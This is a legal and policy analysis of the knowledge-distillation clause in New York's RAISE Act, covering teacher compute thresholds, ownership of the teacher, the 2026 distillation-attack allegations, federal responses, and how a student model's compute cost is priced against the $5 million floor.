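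Song and Zheng describe other uses of distillation that need no larger teacher. A developer can merge several specialist models into one of the same size. In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given a worked solution and teaches another copy that is not given it. These methods would also have fallen outside the definition, no matter how much the student improved.

Total parameters would probably have been the easiest measure to defend, because people in the industry usually use them to rank models by size. Paragraph (a) gives some support for training operations, since it uses them to identify the largest models, but the drafters could have repeated that measure here and did not. With a teacher above 10^26 operations and a much cheaper student, the three measures would usually have given the same result. The choice of measure would have mattered more to a company that transferred skills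 between two of its flagship models.

### "Similar or equivalent capabilities"

The Act's definition of knowledge distillation could describe what the developer was trying to do or what the training achieved. If it describes the aim, a written plan to reproduce the teacher at lower cost would be good evidence, even if the student performed poorly. If it describes the result, someone has to test the teacher and the student.

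Reading the act as a test of results is more convincing than reading it as a test of aims. Almost everyone who distils a model hopes to keep its abilities, so a test of aims would exclude very little, and courts generally avoid readings that leave words without effect. A test of results excludes real cases, because distillation often falls short. In experiments that Song and Zheng discuss, stronger teachers improved students of a fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made them worse. A test of results also fits the act's timing, since the main duties attached before deployment, when the developer would have had a finished student to examine. But a developer could not have been sure during training whether the act would cover the model.

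The act did not specify which tests to use or how close the scores must be for a student model's capabilities to count as similar to its teacher's. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's score in mathematics, which most people would call similar. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 36% of R1's score in mathematics and 26% in programming, which is hard to call similar. The definition leaves unclear whether a student at 65% would count.

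Even on an agreed test, a model's score can depend on how the developer runs it. R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, scored 77.9% on AIME when DeepSeek averaged its individual attempts and 86.7% when DeepSeek took its most common answer to each problem. A developer who gave the teacher one attempt and the student many would make the student look closer to the teacher than it is.

The choice of subjects matters more. DeepSeek tested R1 on about 20 benchmarks, including tests of factual recall, long-document understanding and writing, but it published the students' results on only five, all in mathematics, science or programming. Two of the six students also started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics. The published scores therefore don't show whether the students acquired R1's other abilities.

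Suppose a student model matches its teacher in mathematics but is poor at everything else. On a strict reading it does not qualify, because the definition compares its capabilities with those of the larger model, and the teacher can do far more. The same reading would exclude a student that matched its teacher only in chemistry, although it might be exactly the kind of model the act was meant to control. A regulator could instead compare only the abilities relevant to critical harm, such as helping with weapons or committing crimes on its own. This fits the purpose of the law better, and it would usually exclude the mathematics model but might include the chemistry model. However, the act puts no such limit on "capabilities", and a developer could fairly object that the regulator had added one.

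### "Produced by applying"

Paragraph (b) covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model. It set no minimum share of training data that had to come from the frontier model. Any minimum high enough to exclude trivial uses would also have excluded some of the best-known distilled models. If DeepSeek's 800,000 teaching examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would come to about 0.02% of the text on which Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek started from.

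A better test would measure how much the teacher changed the student. The developer could compare the student with its starting model, or with a version trained in the same way but without the teacher's data. DeepSeek provided evidence of this kind by comparing its 32-billion-parameter student with a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, though the training methods also differed.

At the other extreme, Meta used its very large Llama 4 Behemoth model to teach Maverick during Maverick's main training run. Behemoth supplied targets for most of Maverick's training data, and Meta changed the balance between those targets and the ordinary correct answers during training. Distillation clearly played more than a minor part in producing Maverick.

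A teacher model can also select training data without writing any. Meta had its Llama models mark easy examples and then removed more than half of the data for one stage of Maverick's training. If a company used a paragraph (a) model for this, it would literally be using a larger model to train a smaller one. But the student would learn from the remaining examples, whose answers could all have come from people, so "applying knowledge distillation" would be a strained description.

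Accidental use is the hardest case, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. A developer who trains on such pages has used a larger model's output, so on a very literal reading, every later model trained on the open web could be a student. But the word "applying" suggests a deliberate choice of method. On that view, stray text would not count, but a developer who downloaded a public collection of a frontier model's answers to train on them would have applied distillation, even if someone else had gathered them. To show that any teacher text got in by accident, a developer would need to know where each dataset came from and how it was filtered.

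### Whether the teacher met paragraph (a)

A student model that meets every part of the definition still falls outside the trigger unless its teacher's training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.

Few models passed the operations test when the legislature approved the bill in June 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data above 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI training, expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The list of large models that Epoch AI published in 2025 gives these estimates:

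| Possible teacher | Estimated operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 |

A teacher model's fame was therefore a poor guide to whether it was a frontier model. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gave GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA as examples of teachers that should prompt a company to check whether the law covered it. The analysis did not address whether each was large enough. By Epoch AI's figures, a student of GPT-4 or Llama 3.1-405B would not have met the trigger, regardless of the student's cost or quality.

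The estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens if the developer has published both. Otherwise, it sometimes works backwards from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against models with known figures. It labels its number for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. An outsider might therefore be unable to tell whether the teacher crossed the threshold, though its developer would have known.

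The cost test could exclude a teacher that passed the operations test. Meta reported that its processors each performed 390 trillion operations per second while training Behemoth. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 71 million processor-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its own processors, the run would cost $142 million and pass the cost test. At any price below about $1.40 an hour, it would cost less than $100 million, and the model would not meet paragraph (a). Falling computing prices could therefore have removed some teachers from the definition even if their capabilities stayed the same.

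The act also did not specify how to count the operations for a teacher trained in stages. Suppose the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10^25. The natural reading adds them together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, since all of them went into training the finished teacher. But a student that learned from a copy saved before the reinforcement learning would have had a teacher below the threshold. A developer therefore needed to know which saved version of the teacher had generated the student's training data.

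### Students of students

Paragraph (b) applied only if the teacher was "a frontier model as defined in paragraph (a)". A student that was a frontier model only under paragraph (b) therefore did not qualify as a teacher.

The company with the $150 million teacher and the $8 million student might then distill the student into a third model, small enough for a phone, at a cost of $6 million. That cost is above the floor, and the student is a frontier model. But the third model is not a frontier model, because the student qualifies only under paragraph (b). The student would have to qualify under paragraph (a), which requires more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million, and it cost far less than that.

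The answer would also change if the company reused the original teacher's answers to train the third model, because that model would then have learned directly from a paragraph (a) model as well as from the student. The act did not require a single teacher, so one qualifying teacher among several would probably have been enough.

This created an obvious way around the law. A company could distil its largest model into an intermediate one, then use the intermediate model to generate all the training data for the final one. Some quality would usually be lost at each step, and the extra work would make sense only if the duties were expensive. A regulator could argue that the two steps were a single technique for using the largest model to train the final one. That argument would be stronger if the intermediate model had no other use, but the regulator would still have to overcome the explicit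 reference to paragraph (a).

### The Llama 4 Behemoth calculation

Behemoth is a useful test because Meta published enough to check it and used it openly as a teacher. A commenter on an online forum who was discussing the bill guessed that Behemoth was above 10^26, on the assumption that Meta had trained it as heavily for its size as the other Llama models. Meta's announcement of April 2025 gave 288 billion parameters per token and a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives:

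6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25

This is just over half the threshold and matches Epoch AI's estimate. The commenter's assumption was reasonable but wrong. Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, or about 2,350 for each parameter it uses per token, while Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion, or about 104 for each. Meta would have needed to train Behemoth on about 58 trillion tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold.

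The calculation is uncertain because the 30 trillion tokens describe the mixture for Llama 4 in general, and Behemoth's own total may have been different. Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it, and Epoch AI called its estimate preliminary. Meta's hardware figures do not rule out a larger total. About 32,000 processors at 390 trillion operations per second each would have completed 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 48 days and 10^26 in about 93. According to Analytics India Magazine, the New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. Meta would have had to almost double the published amount of training for Behemoth to cross the 10^26 threshold, which seems unlikely but is possible.

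On the published figures, Maverick was not a frontier model under the distillation trigger, even though it learned from one of the largest publicly described models. By the same figures, Behemoth's compute cost about $74 million at $2 an hour, so Behemoth would have failed the cost test too.

Meta released Maverick while its teacher, Behemoth, was still in training. If Behemoth had crossed 10^26 operations a month later, it would have become a frontier model only after Maverick had learned from it. The fairest approach is to judge the teacher as it was when it supplied the training targets, because otherwise the developer could not know the student's status at release.

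### The records a developer would have needed

The signed text required a large developer to record the safety tests it used to assess a frontier model, with enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It did not require records of how the developer decided whether a model was a frontier model. A careful developer would have kept those records anyway, because the attorney general could have challenged that decision years after the training ended.

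| Point to establish | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Training code and logs for each stage, showing whether the teacher supplied answers, scores or probabilities |
| Smaller student | Total parameters, parameters per token and training operations for both models |
| Similar capabilities | Plans written before training, and results for the starting model, student and teacher on the same tests under the same conditions |
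| Produced by distillation | The source and size of each dataset, the model that wrote it, and any filters for machine-written web text |
| Teacher within paragraph (a) | The exact version of the teacher, its operations at that point, and the prices used to work out its compute cost |
| No other qualifying teacher | The teachers of each intermediate model, and any of their data that the developer reused |

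The developer would have needed to collect most of this evidence during training. It can rerun capability tests later if it keeps copies of the models, but it cannot easily work out afterwards which model wrote a particular answer among millions, or which saved version of an unfinished teacher supplied a set of probabilities. Developers that decided a student was outside the trigger had as much reason to keep the evidence as those that accepted it was inside, because if they were wrong, they would have deployed the model without the protocol and safeguards that the act required.

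## When someone else owns the teacher

The distillation trigger in paragraph (b) required a teacher that met paragraph (a), but the signed text did not specify who had to own that teacher or whether the owner had to agree. A company can distil a model it trained, one it downloaded under a licence, or one it can reach only as a paying customer. On a literal reading, all three kinds of teacher counted. On a narrower reading, the trigger only stopped developers from escaping their duties by releasing small copies of their own large models, and did not apply to models distilled from someone else's.

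### What the wording supports

Paragraph (a) defines a frontier model by the operations and compute cost of its training, and paragraph (b) adopts that definition without mentioning ownership. Other provisions do address control and ownership. In the New York State Senate's copy of the signed text, the cybersecurity part of the safety protocol covers frontier models "within the large developer's control", and another rule transfers the duties to a buyer that acquires all the rights in a model. Anyone arguing for the narrower reading would have to explain why paragraph (b) has no similar language.

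The definition of distillation also mentions training on "the output of" a larger model. The phrase would still have some use under the narrower reading, since a company can train on its own model's output, but it better describes a company training on someone else's model.

Bores's explanation also favours the literal reading. His reason for the clause was DeepSeek, which did not own the OpenAI model he said it had learned from. He also described a company meeting the $100 million spending test through 20 distillations at $5 million each. Under the narrower reading, almost no company could meet the test that way, because one that had trained its own paragraph (a) teacher would have spent over $100 million before distilling its first student.

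The best argument for the narrower reading is that the act defines compute cost as the cost "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". For a teacher, that person is the teacher's developer. If another company distils the model, the student's status depends on an assessment that the teacher's developer may never have published. A court might hesitate to impose a penalty of up to $10 million on a company that could not have known the act covered its model.

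The literal reading is still the better one. The difficulty of finding out a teacher's cost is a reason to reduce a penalty or amend the law, but it does not show that the legislature meant "its own frontier model" when it wrote "a frontier model".

### Three developers with the same student

In a hypothetical case, three companies each spend $8 million distilling the same student from the same $150 million teacher, and each has spent enough on other frontier models to owe duties under the Act. Company A trained the teacher. Company B downloaded it under a licence that lets users train other models. Company C bought access to it and collected its answers in breach of the terms of service.

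| Company | Student's status, literal reading | Student's status, narrower reading | Access to the teacher's training figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (own teacher) | Frontier model | Frontier model | Complete |
| B (licensed teacher) | Frontier model | Not a frontier model | Whatever the teacher's developer discloses |
| C (breach of terms) | Frontier model | Not a frontier model | Public information only |

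Company B's case was mostly hypothetical when the bill passed, because Llama 3.1-405B, the largest downloadable model among the possible teachers listed earlier, was well below the threshold. A larger downloadable teacher could have come from any country. China's Commerce Ministry has claimed that American developers openly distil Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). On the literal reading, an American model distilled from a big enough Chinese teacher would have been a frontier model, and the same rule would have applied if the countries were reversed. Licensing the teacher would not have made Company B responsible for it as well as for the student, because the teacher's developer kept its rights.

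The line between B and C can depend on what a company does with the teacher's answers, since AI companies object mainly to student models that compete with their own. Some sell distillation as a service to customers who want a model fitted to their own work. Toner called the breach of terms a contractual violation. The signed text neither permitted nor prohibited the breach, and it left the owner free to sue under other law.

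The narrower reading would, oddly, have left company C with no safety duties for a student identical to A's. A reading that required the owner's consent would have been odder still, since B would have had duties and C would have escaped them by breaking its contract. A student's ability to help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on whether the teacher's owner gave permission. If anything, C's student needed more scrutiny than A's, because C had no access to A's tests of the teacher.

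### What the student's developer could find out

B and C would each have had to establish that someone else's training run used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The signed text did not require the teacher's developer to publish either figure. A published safety protocol was a clue, since only large developers needed one. But a large developer might have models above and below the threshold, and it could redact trade secrets from the protocol.

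Outside estimates help only when they are well above or below the threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. At the processor speed and $2 hourly price used earlier for Behemoth, that compute would cost between $71 million and $285 million. The model would fail both tests at the bottom of the range and pass both at the top, so someone who had distilled it could not tell from this estimate whether the student was a frontier model.

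The act did not create a presumption that a leading model qualified, require the teacher's developer to answer questions about it, or offer a safe harbour to a company whose sensible estimate was wrong. The words "reasonably assessed" gave whoever trained a model some protection on its cost, but not on the number of operations.

Coverage did not depend on what the student's developer knew, either. The definition of a frontier model has no knowledge requirement, although the drafters included one in other provisions. The 72-hour reporting deadline ran from when a developer learned of an incident, and the ban on false statements applied only to those made knowingly. An honest mistake might have lowered the penalty, which depended on the severity of the violation, but it would not have changed whether the model was covered.

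The attorney general would have had a similar problem, because the side that sues in a civil case normally has to prove its claim. The state would have needed figures for the teacher's operations and cost from a company that was not a defendant. The act let the attorney general read that company's protocol with almost no redactions, but the protocol didn't have to include those figures, so the state would probably have had to subpoena them.

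Company B could have asked the teacher's developer to confirm in writing whether the model met paragraph (a), but Company C could hardly have done so without drawing attention to its breach. If no answer came, a cautious company would have treated the teacher as qualifying and written a safety protocol that the Act might not have required. A less cautious one could have written none and relied on the state's difficulty in proving that the teacher qualified.

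### What the teacher's developer had to test

The company that owned the teacher also had a duty that very likely extended to distillation by outsiders. Its safety protocol had to cover testing for whether the model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The text doesn't specify who would create the new model, but the same list includes misuse, modification and combination with other software, all of which customers and strangers can do.

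The two readings of paragraph (b) also affected the teacher's developer, because an outsider's student model counted for this test only if it would itself be a frontier model. On the narrower reading, the student could qualify only by meeting the paragraph (a) thresholds, so the developer could have left nearly all outside distillation out of its testing.

Whether a student would increase the risk depends on what people can already obtain. A developer could have distilled a cheap trial student from its own model, much as the 2026 chemistry experiment trained unguarded models on a guarded model's harmless answers. It could then have compared the student with the best freely downloadable model. Distillation would have added little risk if the student was no better at weapons-related tasks, but more if it was better and also answered requests that the teacher refused. The developer would then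 have had to judge how much more a student costing over $5 million might learn.

The protocol only had to describe the testing, but a bad test result would have affected the duty to put safeguards in place and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Both were limited by the definition of critical harm, under which harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. By late 2026 a leading laboratory could not easily have called large-scale distillation unforeseeable, but it could still have argued that an attack planned with the help of someone else's student model was not a probable result of selling access to the teacher.

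### When a breach became a safety incident

The list of safety incidents that a large developer might have to report included "unauthorized use of a frontier model". Collecting a model's answers in breach of its terms of service is unauthorised use in the ordinary sense. It is not theft of the model's weights, a separate item on the list, because the distiller never obtains them.

But an event on the list counted as an incident only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Most breaches of contract would not have done so. A start-up that copies a model's style for its customer-service replies has not made a weapon more likely, and a large number of requests is evidence of effort more than danger. The evidence would have had to concern what the outsider sought or obtained. Requests concentrated on hazardous biology might have been enough, as might the release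 of a student model that helped with chemical weapons when its teacher would not.

Coding is a harder case. A model that writes and runs software well could commit computer crimes with no meaningful human involvement, which was one of the act's two routes to critical harm. But ordinary customers also pay for coding ability, so a collection of coding answers would have been weak evidence without some sign of how the student model would be used.

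### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three companies of distillation attacks "with high confidence", based on network and account records and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, and Just Security give Anthropic's figures for two of the three. Google reported a campaign against its Gemini models, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

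Anthropic made a further accusation in September, which Tom's Hardware covers in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the main figures.

| Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity | Source |
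|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hamit |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Just Security |
| Google, early 2026 | Unnamed companies and researchers | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign | The Decoder |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts | Tom's Hardware |
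| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot AI, for a core part of the activity | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in two days | The Tribune |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned. The s1 researchers changed a model's mathematics results with 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 answers could be valuable if they were well chosen.

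On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later made a similar claim, alleging that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation. Hamit notes that some experts also doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models had come out so close together.

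In an advisory issued on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also alleged that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3. This gives official support to Bores's claim that V3 had learned from an American model.

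China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. Four of the companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The agencies also called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, though how much it contributes is disputed. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) observed in the spring that the debate had until then rested on disclosures by the companies that said they were targets.

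The July campaign that OpenAI shut down is a good test of New York's incident rule, although the legislature had replaced the Act's signed text by then. OpenAI saw requests surge on 24 and 25 July and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. If it had recognised a safety incident on 25 July, its report to the state would have been due on 28 July. OpenAI published its account 67 days after the surge, though it also shared its findings with an industry body and through government channels.

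The campaign was clearly unauthorised use. OpenAI warned in general terms that a student trained on its models' hidden reasoning might lack the original safeguards, and that this mattered more as models gained abilities with both civilian and harmful uses. But it described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and did not identify a dangerous model that had resulted from them, so it could reasonably have concluded that it had no incident to report.

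### NSTM-4 and the House bill

The White House set out its position on 23 April in NSTM-4, a memorandum that Kratsios signed. It described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. According to Just Security, the memorandum commits the government to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo, notes that NSTM-4 accepts distillation as legitimate in other settings, including the development of open-weight models, but does not name the powers the government would use against offenders.

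A House bill would provide some of those powers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April. Within 180 days of enactment, the executive branch would have to identify the foreign entities behind "model extraction attacks" and those supplying them with fraudulent accounts. It would also publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president could block their property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031.

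The official title of U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) limits the bill to "closed-source, American-owned" models, so it would not affect company B. The federal bill centers on ownership and consent, which New York's drafters left out. Its stated purpose does not include the size of the teacher or the cost of the student.

The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill, which the House passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes other AI provisions in the defence bill but not this one, and reports that the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

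The federal vocabulary for distillation is still unsettled. A second House bill, from 22 October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

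### What New York could do about a foreign distiller

The signed text could have given the state early warning. An American laboratory that found demonstrable evidence of increased risk would have had 72 hours to report the incident, wherever the people behind it were. The report would have included the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualified. The state could then have asked to see the laboratory's protocol and checked whether the laboratory had planned to test for this kind of use.

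New York could also have imposed duties on the student's developer once the model reached the state. Under the act, deploying a model included making it foreseeably available for others to use, modify or copy, so a foreign laboratory that posted a model's weights for anyone to download had probably deployed it in New York. If the laboratory also met the spending test, the attorney general could have sought penalties or a court order, though a company with no offices, assets or customers in the United States could have ignored any judgment. A New York business that downloaded the weights would not have become responsible for testing the model merely by using it.

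Proving the case would have required cooperation from the teacher's developer, because it held the request logs and the figures needed for paragraph (a), while the foreign company held the training records. An American laboratory that wanted the state to act might therefore have had to disclose how much computation it had used and what that computation had cost.

No reporting law could have stopped the collection. Fedasiuk argues that even a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He proposes that the United States sanction laboratories for large-scale fraud instead. Sanctions and export controls are federal powers. New York would also have lost track of the extracted abilities as they spread. Just Security cites research arguing that other Chinese laboratories acquire them from open-weight releases. A model distilled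 only from such a release was outside paragraph (b) unless the released model had itself met paragraph (a).

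## Pricing the student against the five-million-dollar floor

A student of a qualifying teacher was a frontier model only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A developer would calculate that cost by multiplying hours of computing by a price per hour. The hours were hard to determine because the act did not define "final training run", and the price was hard to determine because cloud providers charge very different rates for the same chip. The legislature settled on that wording late, changing the definition of compute cost twice in the nine days before it passed the bill.

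### How the cost test changed between prints

The versions of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate differ in what they count, how they price it, and what they use the resulting figure for.

| Version | Compute counted | Price used | Floor for the student | Maximum fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prints, March 2025 | Compute "used in training a model" | Average market prices | None | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% |
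| Print A, 3 June | Compute "used in training a model" | Average published market prices | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Print B, 9 June | Compute used in the "final training run" | Average published market prices | Over $5 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

Under the March text, a large developer had to send the attorney general an updated total compute cost every year, and the maximum fine was a percentage of that total. A company that had spent $150 million on a teacher and $8 million on a student could have been fined up to $7.9 million for a first violation. Print A set fixed maximums equal to what the old percentages would give for a company that had spent $200 million. It also dropped the yearly report, so the state lost its regular source of cost figures six days before print B made a student's coverage depend on cost.

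Print B's two changes both favoured developers. It moved the $5 million floor from the definition of "large developer" to the distillation clause, which exempted students below that cost, and its narrower measure of cost put more students below the floor. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on failed attempts and then $4.8 million on the run that works. The compute cost is arguably $5.8 million under the March wording, but $4.8 million under Print B, which counts only the final run. Under Print B, a large developer could have released any number of students at that cost without owing duties for any of them.

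The exemption mattered most for tiny projects. Training the s1 model took about seven hours of processor time, or about $28 at $4 an hour. If its Gemini teacher had met paragraph (a), s1 would have been a frontier model under print A but not under print B.

Print A added the word "published", which probably raised the calculated cost of a run, since big customers usually negotiate lower rates. The change also made the figure easier for an outsider to check.

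### From operations to dollars

The calculation starts from the rule of thumb for operations and adds two steps:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = operations / (effective speed × 3,600)

compute cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI training. Effective speed is the number of operations the chip completes per second in practice, which is well below its advertised maximum.

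Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU, close to the speed that Meta reported for Behemoth, that is 1.25 million GPU-hours, or about 25 days on 2,048 GPUs. The training costs $3.1 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour and $5.6 million at $4.50. It costs exactly $5 million at $4.00, so the student becomes a frontier model at any higher price.

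The result also depends on chip speed. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives about 6 million GPU-hours for training Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its chips averaged about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the 30-billion-parameter student would need 1.7 million GPU-hours, and its cost would cross the floor at about $2.92 per GPU-hour instead of $4.00. Outsiders have to guess the speed, but the developer can get the GPU-hours from its own logs.

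Price is usually the larger source of error. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested a similar formula on DeepSeek-V3 and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million. The hours differ by about a tenth, but the predicted cost is about half the reported cost because the formula used a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour and DeepSeek used $2.

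### Which cloud price

The signed text required the cost of compute to be calculated at average published US cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a large discount would have used the same prices as everyone else. The text began with "the cost incurred to pay for compute", which sounds like the developer's actual bill, but the cloud-price requirement has to control because it would otherwise have no effect.

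Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used to train large models, vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found hourly rates from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies, with Google's list price at about $11.06. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites one aggregator's median of about $3.39. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* puts one-year contracts at around $2.35 in March 2026.

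Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells blocks of GPU time in advance. Spheron, a competitor, gives AWS's H100 rate as $5.19 after an increase on 1 July 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97. AWS may have raised the price again, since its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* announced a revision for October. But $5.97 is also Spheron's figure for the newer H200, so IntuitionLabs may have confused the two chips.

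The 30-billion-parameter student, at 1.25 million GPU-hours, would cost:

| Type of H100 price | Price per GPU-hour | Student's compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplace | $1.38 | $1.7 million |
| One-year contract | $2.35 | $2.9 million |
| Aggregator's median | $3.39 | $4.2 million |
| AWS advance reservation, July 2026 | $5.19 | $6.5 million |
| Google list price | $11.06 | $13.8 million |

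The act called for an average but did not specify how to calculate it, and no single row is that average. Suppose five providers charge $2, $3, $3.40, $5 and $12. The median, $3.40, gives a cost of $4.25 million, and the mean, $5.08, gives $6.35 million. A mean weighted by each provider's sales would give another figure, but providers rarely publish their sales.

A developer would also have had to decide which kinds of rental to include in the average. Spot capacity is cheap because the provider can take it back at short notice, so it is poorly suited to a 25-day run on 2,048 chips, for which a large advance reservation works much better. But the act did not limit the average to rentals of a suitable size, so a developer could have defended including small marketplaces.

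The act also did not limit the average to the type of chip used. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a November 2026 median of $1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and slower, cheaper chips. At that price the student would cost only $2 million. The sensible reading is that a developer should price the chips it used, because an hour on a slow chip provides less training than an hour on a fast one.

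Ready-made price indexes would have helped, but they may not fit the act's wording, which asked for an average of published prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of rental prices from many kinds of provider, combined with surveys of contract prices. The index is public, but some of the prices behind it may not be. A court would probably still have accepted a respected index as a reasonable estimate, especially if the developer used the same one for all its models.

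### Counting the teacher's work

The cost of training the teacher does not count towards the student's $5 million. The floor in paragraph (b) applied to the compute cost of the model "produced by applying knowledge distillation", which is the student. A paragraph (a) teacher cost over $100 million, so if its training counted, every student would exceed $5 million and the floor would have no purpose.

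It is less clear whether the cost of running the teacher to produce answers or probabilities counts. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, a third of what training takes. Suppose the teacher is the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier 10^26 example, and it supplies probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens of the student's training text. That takes 10^25 operations, over five times as many as the student's own training, and adds 6.9 million GPU-hours at the same speed. The combined cost of training the student and running the teacher would cross the floor at about 61 cents per GPU-hour, well below any price in the table.

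If the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies probabilities during training, its compute is literally "used in the final training run". The definition is not limited to the student's calculations, so the regulator would have a stronger argument than a developer who replied that the act counts only the cost of training the student and that nobody is training the teacher. But the developer could run the teacher first, save its probabilities and train the student from the saved files. The teacher's work would then look like data preparation, which happens before the run, so two developers could perform nearly the same distillation and arrive at very different compute costs.

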